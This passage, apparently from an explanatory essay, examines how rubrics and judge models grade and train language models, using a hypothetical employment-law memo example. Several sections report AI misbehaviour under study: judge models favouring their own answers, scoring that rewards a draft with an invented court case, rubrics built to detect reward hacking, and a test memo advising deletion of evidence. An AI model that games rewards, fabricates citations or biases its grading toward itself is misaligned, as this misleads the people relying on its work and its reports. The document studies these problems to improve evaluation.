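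Breaking the rules can sometimes solve this. If the bank's four steps only work together, it makes sense to give no credit for three, but then a model that gets three steps right receives the same mark as one that gets none. Fennelly and colleagues suggest that future versions of APEX could label criteria that depend on each other. A label would record the connection, but somebody would still have to decide how it should change the score.

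The demand for objectivity affects which tasks people write. Wang and colleagues asked contributors to word their requests so that good answers wouldn't need to be creative, because even people find originality hard to judge consistently. This makes the test more reliable, but a model trained on such tasks would get no credit for finding an unusual way to structure a deal.

Objective criteria can cover more than facts. In ProfBench, 62.9 per cent of the criteria concern reasoning and 34.1 per cent concern finding the right information. The weakness of objective criteria is clearest in the categories that depend most on judgement. In the bank's rubric, the criterion for handling uncertainty requires the answer to state at least five assumptions from a list of seven, and one for practical utility requires at least three numerical warning signs. An experienced bank treasurer might state only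 two assumptions because the others make no difference to this bank's decision, and she would get no points for that criterion. Choosing what to leave out is part of handling uncertainty well, but a grader can count assumptions much more easily than judge whether the omissions were wise.

Authors also make marking easier by putting more detail in the request. Scale encouraged contributors to hint at the relevant jurisdiction, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. ProfBench's requests average about 2,000 characters and usually contain several related questions, so a rubric is less likely to penalise a sound answer for taking a different approach. One consulting request gives word limits for each part and explains how to calculate every cost. In practice, an employer in a hurry might send a lawyer two lines about dismissing an employee and leave out the state, her record and the reason.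 Part of the lawyer's job is to notice that these details are missing, and a request that supplies them doesn't test whether a model would notice.

Another problem is that weights rarely come from an estimate of how much harm a mistake would do. PRBench takes its weights from the severity levels, and ProfBench rates criteria from "additional" to "critical". Gunjal and colleagues assigned numbers to labels by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. Scale did ask experts to record the economic consequence of each PRBench question, such as avoiding a penalty or structuring a deal efficiently, but that information applies to the question as a whole and is separate from the weights.

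In the employment rubric, the retaliation risk is worth five times as much as opening with the conclusion. A retaliation lawsuit would harm the employer far more than five times as much as having to read further to find the conclusion. But the most important point in a PRBench rubric can count for only 10 times as much as the least important, and in ProfBench the limit is four times. Some limit is probably necessary for training, since a model would learn little about the smaller points if one criterion determined nearly the whole score. The weights therefore give a rough ranking of what matters and shouldn't be read as a measure of harm.

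Because points are added up, an answer can score well while missing the most important criteria. PRBench's definition says that an answer without a critically important element fails to address the question. The bank's rubric has 17 criteria worth 124 points, and four of the criteria are labelled critically important. An answer could in principle miss all four and still collect 84 points, or 68 per cent. Fennelly and colleagues similarly say that an APEX answer that scores 60 per cent might be effectively useless.

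Weights can also be estimated from overall grades. *Autorubric* estimated the missing weights for a set of chemistry exams by comparing the marks that teaching assistants gave with the criteria each answer met. For three of the four questions, the estimated weights explained nearly all the variation in the marks. A data company could do the same with memos if lawyers gave each one an overall grade. These weights would reflect how lawyers value each point in practice, which is an improvement on choosing numbers in advance, but they would still be opinions about importance.

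Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weighted sums brittle and difficult to tune. They also tried showing a judge model the whole rubric and asking for a single mark. This lets the judge consider how the points interact, such as when a response gives a warning and then reckless advice. But nobody can see exactly how the judge reached the mark, and making that visible was one of the main reasons for writing a rubric.

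### When a model writes the first draft

ProfBench's 80 tasks took experts 10 to 20 hours each, or 800 to 1,600 hours in total. A developer that needs thousands of rubrics therefore has a reason to let a language model draft them. Gunjal and colleagues used models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each request and label each criterion's importance. Other projects use models for only part of the work. Contributors to Mercor's APEX received immediate feedback from a reviewing tool built on language models, but remained responsible for what they submitted.

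*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common defects in rubrics that a model writes directly from a request. The model may leave out an essential criterion, or write one so loosely that a bad answer meets it. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name of the capital. The employment rubric would have the second defect if criterion A were only "Discusses retaliation." A memo could then earn 10 points for telling the employer that retaliation law doesn't protect internal complaints.

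To find such gaps, Yang and colleagues had one model write answers that met every criterion but still failed the task. A second model checked that each answer was bad, and a third revised the rubric to catch the problem. They repeated this for up to seven rounds. They then tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better, counting a tie as half right. Accuracy was 70.1 per cent for rubrics drafted in one go, 77.1 per cent for the repaired ones, and 74.0 per cent for the best existing method they tested.

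That is a useful improvement, but the repaired rubrics still got nearly a quarter of the comparisons wrong. These comparisons covered subjects such as mathematics, coding, general knowledge and safety, so the error rate for legal or financial memos could be higher or lower. Models wrote, attacked and repaired the rubrics without expert help.

Drafts can contain outright errors too, as did the rubric in *ImpossibleRubrics* that gave full credit for a false "0.0%". They can also favour the model that wrote them. Wang and colleagues criticise DeepResearch-Bench, a test of research reports, because Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both its criteria and its reference answers. Gemini then scored more than 97 per cent of the maximum on every measure, far ahead of the other models. It may have been good at the tasks, but the scores can't show how good because Gemini also set the standard.

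Having an expert edit the draft should remove some of these faults, though none of these studies tested this. An employment lawyer would quickly spot a wrong filing deadline, but she is more likely to miss a criterion the model left out, especially if the rest of the list looks thorough. If she wrote down her own essential points before opening the draft, she could check it against them.

She could also borrow the method from *Rubric Armor* and ask a model for a memo that meets every criterion but that no lawyer should send. The memo could open with the conclusion, warn about retaliation, advise the employer to wait for the records, give the correct deadline and list three kinds of document to gather, then suggest deleting any messages that look bad. It would still get full marks on criteria A to F, which would show her that the rubric has no criterion against destroying evidence.

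## How drafts are graded and how far experts agree

Once the employment rubric is finished, a grader can use it to mark any memo that a model writes for the employer. The grader reads the request and the memo, then marks each criterion as met or not met and gives a short reason, ideally one that points to a passage. For criterion B, the advice to wait, the reason might be that the third paragraph tells the employer to hold off until somebody has read the employee's appraisals. A reviewer then confirms or changes the marks and reasons.

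A written reason makes a mark easier to check, but the check can still fail. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, notes that a quotation shows which passage the grader relied on, but doesn't prove that the passage meets the criterion. Nagl also cites evidence that graders who see an earlier grade shift their own towards it, so a reviewer who reads the first set of marks checks them less reliably than one who marks the draft blind. Organisers of high-stakes exams also have graders practise on the same scripts, and have two graders mark each script independently. They mix in scripts with known scores, without telling graders which ones they are, to see who has become harsher or more lenient.

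### Four drafts of the employment memo

Suppose a model produces four drafts. Draft 1 is short. It opens with the conclusion, warns about retaliation and tells the employer to wait, but gives no filing deadline or list of documents. Draft 2 does everything the lawyer asked for but supports its advice with a court case that doesn't exist. Draft 3 warns about retaliation and offers little else. Draft 4 has all the substance but leaves the conclusion until the second page. A draft can earn at most 26 points.

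| Draft | Criteria met | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, E | 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 | 0.69 |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 26 − 8 = 18 | 0.69 |
| 3 | A | 10 | 0.38 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 24 | 0.92 |

A sound but thin memo therefore scores the same as a full one that invents a case. Whether that is reasonable depends on who reads the memo next. A supervising lawyer who checks citations could delete the case in a minute and would then have the best of the four drafts. An employer who relies on the case in a dispute would be much worse off than with draft 1. Even a penalty of −10, the limit in PRBench, would help only a little, because draft 2 would still score 0.62, far above draft 3, which invents nothing.

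A single mark can also change the score a lot. A grader who doesn't look up the citation will give draft 2 full marks. If draft 1 says only to "review her file before taking further steps", a strict grader might decide that this isn't clear advice to wait, which would lower the draft's score from 0.69 to 0.46.

Scoring systems differ in how they treat very bad answers. Under PRBench's formula, a memo containing only an invented case scores −8 out of 26, or −0.31. Only a model's average across all tasks has a floor of zero. *Autorubric*, the software for grading with rubrics, raises every negative score to zero, so this memo would get the same score as a blank page.

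### When a model takes over the marking

One pass through Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts produces 320,000 answers, too many for people to mark. Each answer has 7 to 20 criteria, so marking each criterion separately would take between 2.2 and 6.4 million marks. At a minute per mark, doctors would need between 37,000 and 107,000 hours. Developers can instead have experts mark a small sample, use it to test a judge model, and let the judge mark the rest.

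*Autorubric* gives the judge one criterion at a time. The judge returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with one or two sentences of explanation that cite evidence from the answer. One judge therefore makes six separate decisions about each employment memo. A judge that can't search for cases should answer "cannot assess" on criterion F. But in most of its tests, *Autorubric* left criteria that the judge couldn't assess out of the score, which would give draft 2 full marks. It also warns that a model may construct its explanation after making its decision, so even a convincing explanation doesn't replace human review.

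Judges grade somewhat more accurately when they see examples. On 819 marking decisions from university chemistry exams, *Autorubric* raised a judge's accuracy from 78.0 to 80.7 per cent by showing it five marked answers. The examples corrected 54 wrong decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong. An older model trained to grade these exams had reached 86.8 per cent. Rubrics also help. Gunjal and colleagues tested whether judges would score a doctor-approved answer above a deliberately altered one. Judges of every size did better with a rubric, and the smallest improved most.

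### Measuring agreement

Before trusting a judge, a developer needs to know how often it agrees with experts and how often the experts agree with each other. The percentage of matching grades can be misleading, because two graders who marked at random would still agree on many criteria. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

Suppose two lawyers each mark the same 100 criteria, each passes half of them, and they give the same mark on 80. If they had tossed coins, they would have agreed on about 50. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

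(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The result depends heavily on how many criteria the graders pass. If both lawyers had passed 90 of the 100, they would have been expected to agree on 82 by chance, and the same 80 matching marks would give a kappa slightly below zero. This problem arose in *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), where two experts rated legal issues that a model had extracted from court judgments. The experts agreed closely but gave most items the same rating, so the paper treats kappa as unstable there and relies mainly on other measures.

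Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three judge models mark the same answers to 101 PRBench tasks. Agreement between the two experts, measured by kappa, was 0.589. Average agreement with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers used o4-mini for the rest of their work because it was cheaper.

The two best judges' lead over the experts means little, because the experts were slightly ahead on macro F1, a measure that gives equal importance to met and not-met marks, at 0.813 against 0.802 and 0.801. A judge that agrees with experts only as often as they agree with each other isn't necessarily reliable either, because it could be making as many mistakes as either of them. If every criterion has a right answer and each expert gets one in ten wrong at random, two experts would agree 82 per cent of the time, but a grader who made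 no mistakes would agree with each of them 90 per cent of the time.

A panel's average grade is much more reliable than a single expert's grade. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96.

PRBench's modest kappa is compatible with the 93.9 per cent agreement on its criteria. The kappa measures how far experts agreed on whether a particular answer met a criterion, while the 93.9 per cent measures whether they thought each criterion was justified. Two lawyers can agree that the memo should tell the employer to wait, but disagree about whether "review her file before taking further steps" does so. Unlike the kappa, the 93.9 per cent is also not corrected for chance agreement.

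### How far experts agree in other fields

Physicians disagree about as often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 marks from 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion. The physicians split on 22.5 per cent of these combinations. They marked the criterion as met 77 per cent of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, is a little under 0.4 by a rough calculation. HealthBench reports agreement of 55 to 75 per cent, both between physicians and between physicians and models. That range is probably lower than the split rate would suggest because HealthBench's measure gives the rarer not-met marks as much total weight as the met marks.

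Two newer tests found similar agreement. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6 per cent of items. *LexRubric* (2026) compared a judge model with three legal experts on open-ended legal tasks and found average agreement of 79.4 per cent.

Experts don't agree much more often when they choose between whole pieces of work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations, experts compared unlabelled work by professionals and models. They spent over an hour on each comparison on average and wrote detailed justifications. They agreed with each other 70.8 per cent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7 per cent of the time. Picking winners at random would give 50 per cent agreement. When one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, these percentages count it as half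 an agreement.

| Source | Graders compared | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Two legal or financial experts | Not given | 0.589 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Experts and the two best judge models | Not given | 0.603 and 0.605 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Physicians, usually two | 77.5% | Just under 0.4 (rough calculation) |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Two physicians | 75.6% | 0.512 |
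| *LexRubric* | Legal experts and a judge model | 79.4% | 0.589 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Experts choosing the better work | 70.8%, ties as half | Not used |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Experts and an automated grader | 65.7%, ties as half | Not used |

These tests used different answers, criteria and ways of counting, so small differences between rows don't show that members of one profession agree more than members of another. Still, the results make it hard to argue that professionals share a single standard that only needs to be written down as a rubric.

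Agreement also depends on the quality of the work. GDPval's experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 1.9 per cent of cases involving answers that almost everyone passed, but in 38.5 per cent of cases involving answers that failed more often than they passed. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since near-unanimous marks leave little room for disagreement. A developer who measures agreement on obviously good and bad drafts will therefore overestimate it for close choices, such as the one between drafts 1 and 2.

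High agreement wouldn't prove that graders were measuring quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, then asked practising attorneys to judge them. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their choices had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for their rubric scores was only 0.150, and model graders showed the same pattern.

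That is a serious result for anyone who relies on rubrics, though it comes from only 30 tasks. The researchers also set the quality levels themselves, and a polished answer could make a better overall impression without meeting many more criteria. Even so, the result suggests that attorneys recognised differences in quality that their rubric marks mostly did not reflect.

Grading an answer point by point improves agreement on some questions more than others. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) had legal experts grade answers as a whole and then point by point. Agreement about correctness improved by 11 per cent, but agreement about relevance stayed low. Lawyers can look up whether a filing deadline is right, but they have to use their judgement to decide whether an employer needed to know about it.

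### Where judge models go wrong

Judge models are often too generous. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, *Autorubric*'s judge scored answers an average of 0.17 higher than the reference labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded several models' answers to a written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Although it had been given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, its scores were uniformly higher than the human examiners'. It broadly agreed with them about style and language, but it praised the answers' use of law and logic where the examiners had found numerous weaknesses.

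AI judges aren't always too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested questions about statutes, an AI judge failed 15 per cent of the answers that people had accepted and passed only about 3 per cent of those that people had rejected. It tended to reject correct answers that lacked detail. That test compared answers with official ones, whereas the Polish exam required the judge to assess legal arguments. This may explain why one judge was too strict and the other too lenient, although GPT-4o was also given the correct analysis.

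Two AI judges can also disagree. *Autorubric* used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to mark research reports against the same 931 criteria. Both ranked the three research systems in the same order, but Sonnet gave OpenAI's system 0.620 and Gemini gave it 0.771. They agreed on 78.5 per cent of marks, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed most on criteria about critical analysis, which are the closest to professional judgement. Their disagreement rate was 27.9 per cent on those, compared with 14 to 15 per cent on criteria about listing items or depth of coverage.

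Some judges also favour their own work, even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this using criteria that a program could check. Among criteria that an answer had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models. On coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answers, though such errors were rare and it marked 97 per cent of the tests correctly.

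No program can check HealthBench grades, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judge models as the standard. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did, and across judges, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Two Llama models graded their own answers more harshly than other models' answers. Criteria that subtract points were especially vulnerable to bias, so criterion F may be too. A panel of judges from different developers reduced self-preference in the tests with known answers but didn't remove it.

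Pombal and colleagues also found much stronger self-preference when a judge compared two answers than when it applied a rubric. This complicates the case for replacing rubrics with comparisons. Comparison best recovered the intended order of the legal answers, but it may also be the method most biased against rival models' answers. GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts about work from OpenAI's stronger models. The risk of self-preference is most direct at developers such as DeepSeek, whose model judges its own answers during training.

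### Why two experts give different marks

Some disagreements come from mistakes. For example, one lawyer might miss the sentence that lists the documents, or not look up a citation. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that some contractors are tired or put in little effort, and that models help the company catch them.

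Consistently harsh or lenient graders explain very little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variation in marks. Excluding seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Momentary slips could matter a great deal, but nobody can tell from this data because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

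Other disagreements come from ambiguity in the request, the answer or the criterion. The employer's request doesn't name a state, so a memo might say that the filing deadline is "usually 180 days". One lawyer would accept that for criterion C, another would insist on the 300-day alternative, and neither would be wrong. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases when the prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, and on 13.2 per cent when it had neither problem.

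Lawyers can also interpret the request and the criterion in the same way and still give different advice. One might always tell the employer to wait. Another might say that if records show the decision to dismiss the employee was made before she complained, going ahead as planned is easier to defend than an unexplained delay. Criterion B matches the first lawyer's advice, so a memo that argues well for the second position loses six points.

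HealthBench gives little support to the idea that disagreement over unsettled medical questions causes most of the splits between graders. When the physicians who labelled the prompts judged the medical question unsettled, graders split on 13.4 per cent of cases, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty. Doctors who disagree about a treatment may still agree on whether an answer states that the evidence is unclear. But these labels describe whole prompts, and they explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

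German law makes more allowance for real disagreement among professionals than most rubrics do. According to Nagl, an examiner may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, although a weakly argued one can earn fewer points. Nagl found no study that tested whether automatic graders follow this rule. A rubric could follow it by giving points for an argued choice between waiting and proceeding, but the judge would then have to assess the argument as well as check for a recommendation.

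### What happens to a split mark

When experts give the same draft different marks, the right response depends on the cause. If one of them made a mistake, the draft needs another look. If a criterion is ambiguous, it needs rewriting. If they have a real difference of opinion, it is worth recording. But a data company sees only that the marks differ, and finding out why takes expert time, so it is simpler to apply one rule to every disagreement.

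Suppose three lawyers mark draft 1 and two of them think it meets criterion B. The rule decides its score:

| Rule | Treatment of criterion B | Score of draft 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the criterion | Leave its 6 points out of the total | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| Take the majority | Award all 6 points | 18/26 = 0.69 |
| Ask an adjudicator | Award 6 points or none | 0.69 or 0.46 |
| Keep both views | Award two-thirds of the points | 16/26 = 0.62 |

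Discarding contested criteria makes the remaining marks more consistent. It can also remove biased criteria, since Pombal and colleagues found that low agreement between judges helps identify criteria prone to self-preference. But it could also remove the criteria that most need professional judgement, leaving mostly checks on dates and formatting.

A majority vote needs at least three graders, and 94.1 per cent of HealthBench's cases had exactly two. Majority voting also works badly when one grader knows something the others don't. If one lawyer looks up the invented case and two don't, the majority will pass a false citation. *Autorubric* lets users choose other rules. One of these, under which a single vote is enough, would be safer for criterion F.

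In adjudication, another expert settles disagreements between graders. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used it to compare physicians with an automated grader. Three senior physicians marked the same criteria without seeing one another's marks. The researchers checked each physician's marks against those the other two agreed on, and a fourth physician decided where those two differed.

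When an adjudicator settles a disagreement between graders, the adjudicator's opinion is treated as the right answer, even if the graders had good reasons to differ. In *JHealthBench-L*, the final marks were somewhat closer to one physician's than to the other's, with agreement scores of 0.898 and 0.858. A model that agreed with the second physician would look slightly worse than one that agreed with the first.

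Borgohain and Mariathas prefer to keep all the marks, so that a developer can tell whether a model was wrong or agreed with a minority of physicians. This preserves the most information, but training still requires one number for each answer. Awarding two-thirds of the points provides that number but doesn't show whether one of the three lawyers was careless or they really disagreed.

### Whose standard prevails

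These rules also determine whose idea of good work the model learns. A majority vote favours the consensus of whoever the data company hired. Adjudication favours a few senior people, whose views may be better informed or just more idiosyncratic. A developer could also side with the people who will use the answer.

Foody discussed this choice with the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025, mostly in relation to poetry. He said Mercor wanted its poets to agree somewhat, but that too much consensus would miss unusual cases. Asked about poems that ordinary readers prefer but people with refined taste consider worse, he said the company generally thinks about what "power users" of AI products would want. He acknowledged that this sometimes differs from the view of the top 1 per cent of experts. He said there was "really no correct answer" on whether to follow consensus or a handful of leading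 experts, and that AI developers would make different choices.

Foody's company supplies experts to those developers, so he has little reason to tell them which standard to use. His answer is also easier to accept for poetry than for law, because a poem is meant to be enjoyed, while an employer who likes a legal memo may still lose a retaliation case. Users know best what they need on matters such as length and tone, which criterion E covers. They are poor judges of criteria A and C, which cover questions they bring to a lawyer because they don't know the answer.

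An examiner in Germany sets a personal standard for a task and must apply it to every script, though another examiner may set a different one. A training set built by hundreds of contractors can combine many standards, and a judge model's interpretation of each criterion can add further variation. According to Foody, the researchers and product managers who commission the data have the final say. A lawyer who knows the developer only as "the client" may never learn whether the developer wanted her own best judgement, the view most lawyers would take, or the memo an employer would want.

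## How the grades train the model

After grading, the developer has the employer's request, a rubric, the lawyer's reference answer and four scored drafts. The thin memo (draft 1) and the full one with an invented case (draft 2) both scored 0.69, draft 3 scored 0.38 and draft 4 scored 0.92. The model itself hasn't changed yet. To change it, the developer can train it to copy the reference answer, turn the scores into preference pairs, or use the scores as the reward. Some projects combine these methods.

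### Copying, comparing and scoring

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy example memos. It needs no judge to grade the model's memos, and it can teach the model to do something it never does unprompted, such as asking when the employer first decided to dismiss the employee. But the model has to match every word, and the training doesn't distinguish the one sentence that keeps the employer out of court from the many that merely connect paragraphs. The training also includes no bad memos, and it counts an equally good memo with a different structure as a mistake.

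A rubric can still decide what the model copies. *Writer-R1* (2026), a study of open-ended writing, had a larger model produce five candidate answers to each request and used rubrics to select the ones a smaller model would imitate. The study compared two ways of building the rubrics, and reinforcement learning improved the results of both. But the model trained only by imitation, with the better rubrics, beat the model trained with the weaker rubrics and reinforcement learning. The margin was small, 0.050 on a test called WritingBench, but in that experiment better rubrics helped more than adding reinforcement learning.

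To make preference pairs, the developer takes two drafts of the same memo and labels the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The developer can train a reward model on these pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did with contractors' rankings, or use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on the pairs without a reward model. Gunjal and colleagues list several projects that used checklists for preference training, mostly in safety, instruction following and creative writing.

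The four drafts form six pairs, one of which is a tie. As with any preference data, the other five record which draft won but not why. Draft 4 beats draft 1 because it gives the filing deadline and lists the documents, even though its conclusion comes late. A model trained on that pair could learn to include deadlines, to put conclusions late or simply to write more. The pairs also leave out the margin, so draft 4's 6-point win over draft 1 counts the same as its 14-point win over draft 3. Worse, draft 2 is chosen over draft 3 despite containing an invented case.

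Over thousands of pairs, these accidents should partly cancel out, unless invented cases tend to appear in memos that are otherwise better. A developer could also select pairs that differ on only one criterion. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based rewards, criticizes methods built on overall reward models for often treating the training process as a "black box". Training a reward model on pairs derived from rubrics has the same problem, though the labels are better informed.

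Pairs of drafts have practical advantages. The developer can collect, grade and check them once, before training starts. Comparing two drafts also cancels out some grading errors, because a judge that scores both too high by the same amount still picks the better one.

When the score is used as the reward, a judge has to grade new answers throughout training. But the model gets feedback on its current mistakes, and the size of each difference in score affects the training.

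| Route | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the reference answer | The full wording of one good answer | Other good answers, bad answers and the reasons for preferring one |
| Preference pairs | Which draft won | The margin and the criteria that decided it |
| Score as reward | The margin between drafts | Which criteria produced each total |

### From a score to a change in the model

Gunjal and colleagues call their version of the third route Rubrics as Rewards. Its basic formula is a weighted average:

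reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. For rubrics that subtract points, like the lawyer's, PRBench and *Autorubric* divide by the positive weights only.

Training then follows the usual loop of sampling, scoring and adjusting. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against that prompt's rubric. Each run fitted on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips.

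Their other version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10, did best overall. It also needs only one judgement per answer, while the weighted average needs one per criterion. Under the weighted average, drafts 1 and 2 have to tie. A judge giving an overall mark could decide that an invented case ruins a memo, or that it is a minor flaw in a thorough one, and the lawyer who wrote the rubric couldn't control which.

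The algorithm in the loop is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It never asks whether a draft is good in absolute terms. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the calculation:

advantage = (the draft's reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. For the four memos the average is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.19.

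| Draft | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1: sound but thin | 0.69 | +0.10 |
| 2: full, with an invented case | 0.69 | +0.10 |
| 3: little beyond the warning | 0.38 | −1.51 |
| 4: full, conclusion on page two | 0.92 | +1.31 |

A positive advantage makes the words of a draft more likely next time, and a negative one makes them less likely. The algorithm limits the size of each step and usually penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point. Here it strongly encourages memos like draft 4 and discourages memos like draft 3. It also slightly encourages draft 2, including its invented case.

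A draft's advantage depends on the other drafts in its group. Draft 1's advantage is slightly positive only because draft 3 is so poor. If the model had written a memo as good as draft 4 in place of draft 3, draft 1 would have an advantage of −1.00 for the same text.

Criterion A, the retaliation warning, is worth more than any other criterion in the rubric, but it has no effect on this group. All four drafts meet it, so each gains 10 points, which cancel out when the algorithm subtracts the average. The advantages would be the same if the lawyer had made it worth 1 point or 100. They would also be the same if she awarded 8 points for avoiding an invented case instead of subtracting 8 for including one, because that would raise all four totals by 8 points.

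The algorithm also has no information about which part of a memo earned the points. As Bansal and colleagues explain, every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so draft 4's late conclusion is reinforced as much as its correct deadline. GRPO gets only one number for the whole answer, although Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, a paper from the data company Surge AI, claim that rubrics give the training algorithm targeted feedback about which aspects of the work need to improve. A person who reads the marks does get that feedback. GRPO separates good features from bad ones only statistically, over many drafts that combine them differently. That works reasonably well for common features, such as opening with the conclusion, but a rare fault may not appear often enough for the model to learn to avoid it.

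### Letting one fault cancel the rest

A supervising lawyer might say that a memo with an invented case deserves no credit. If the developer follows her advice and sets draft 2's score to zero, the average falls to 0.50 and the standard deviation rises to 0.35. The table below also shows what happens under the original rubric if the judge doesn't look up the case and gives draft 2 full marks.

| Draft | Advantage as graded | Invented case sets score to zero | Judge misses the invented case |
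|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.10 | +0.56 | −0.24 |
| 2 | +0.10 | −1.44 | +1.04 |
| 3 | −1.51 | −0.33 | −1.53 |
| 4 | +1.31 | +1.22 | +0.72 |

As the lawyer wanted, the zero changes the signal for draft 2 from mild encouragement to strong discouragement. It also makes draft 3, a memo that says almost nothing, look better by comparison. The model is now discouraged much less from writing such a memo, even though draft 3 hasn't changed.

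Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) include a veto of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, where failure on a critical criterion can cancel the rewards from all the others. Their example is a rubric that detects reward hacking, so they were guarding against cheating more than against professional errors like a false citation. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary score by 1 for each rule the answer obeys and by 0 for each one it breaks, so a single violation reduces the reward to zero. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, a confirmed error can cancel credit for both the final answer and the other criteria.

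Huang and colleagues also describe adjustments for pairs of criteria that affect each other. This could help with the memo that warns about retaliation and then recommends dismissing the employee that afternoon, since the warning would earn no credit alongside that recommendation. But someone would have to specify these interactions for every rubric, and a lawyer paid by the task has little time to do so.

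A less drastic option is to compare the drafts on each criterion before adding up the results. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) normalises each criterion's scores separately before combining them. A simple version for the memos would standardise the scores on each criterion across the four drafts, then apply the weights. Draft 1 would rank above draft 2, because only one draft invents a case and standardising makes an unusual mark count for more.

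Any veto makes grading mistakes more harmful. If the judge mistook a real but obscure case for an invented one, it would give zero to what might be the best memo in the group. The opposite mistake also does harm, as the last column of the table shows. Draft 2 is encouraged most strongly of the four, and draft 1's advantage turns negative even though the judge graded it correctly. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) reports the same effect in medical training, where correcting one wrongly awarded criterion could reverse the sign of an answer's advantage.

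Mehta and colleagues try to catch these mistakes before training. The person who writes a criterion grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct mark changes, and checks that the judge's mark changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration until the writer narrowed the definition. For criterion F, the lawyer could insert a false citation into a good memo and see whether the judge detected it.

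### When every draft gets the same mark

If all the drafts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This often happens when the reward is pass or fail. Bansal and colleagues calculate that if a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, all the attempts in a group of eight will receive the same reward 43 per cent of the time, almost always because they all failed. Partial credit reduces the problem. In their experiment, which trained a model to rewrite search queries, rewards varied within 44 per cent of groups under a detailed scoring system, compared with 6.5 per cent under pass or fail.

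Individual criteria can still be uninformative, as the retaliation warning was. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that between 52.3 and 80.5 per cent of criteria, depending on the model and the subject, received the same mark on every answer in a group. A contractor might spend hours on a rubric only for half or more of its criteria to have no effect on a given update.

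The remedy depends on whether every draft meets the criterion or none does. When every draft meets a criterion, *RuACT* (2026) splits it into finer ones. Criterion A might become one for explaining that a dismissal a week after a complaint looks suspicious, and another for explaining that the law can protect the employee even if her complaint is unfounded. In *RuACT*'s tests, finer criteria raised the average contrast between answers from 0.053 to 0.365.

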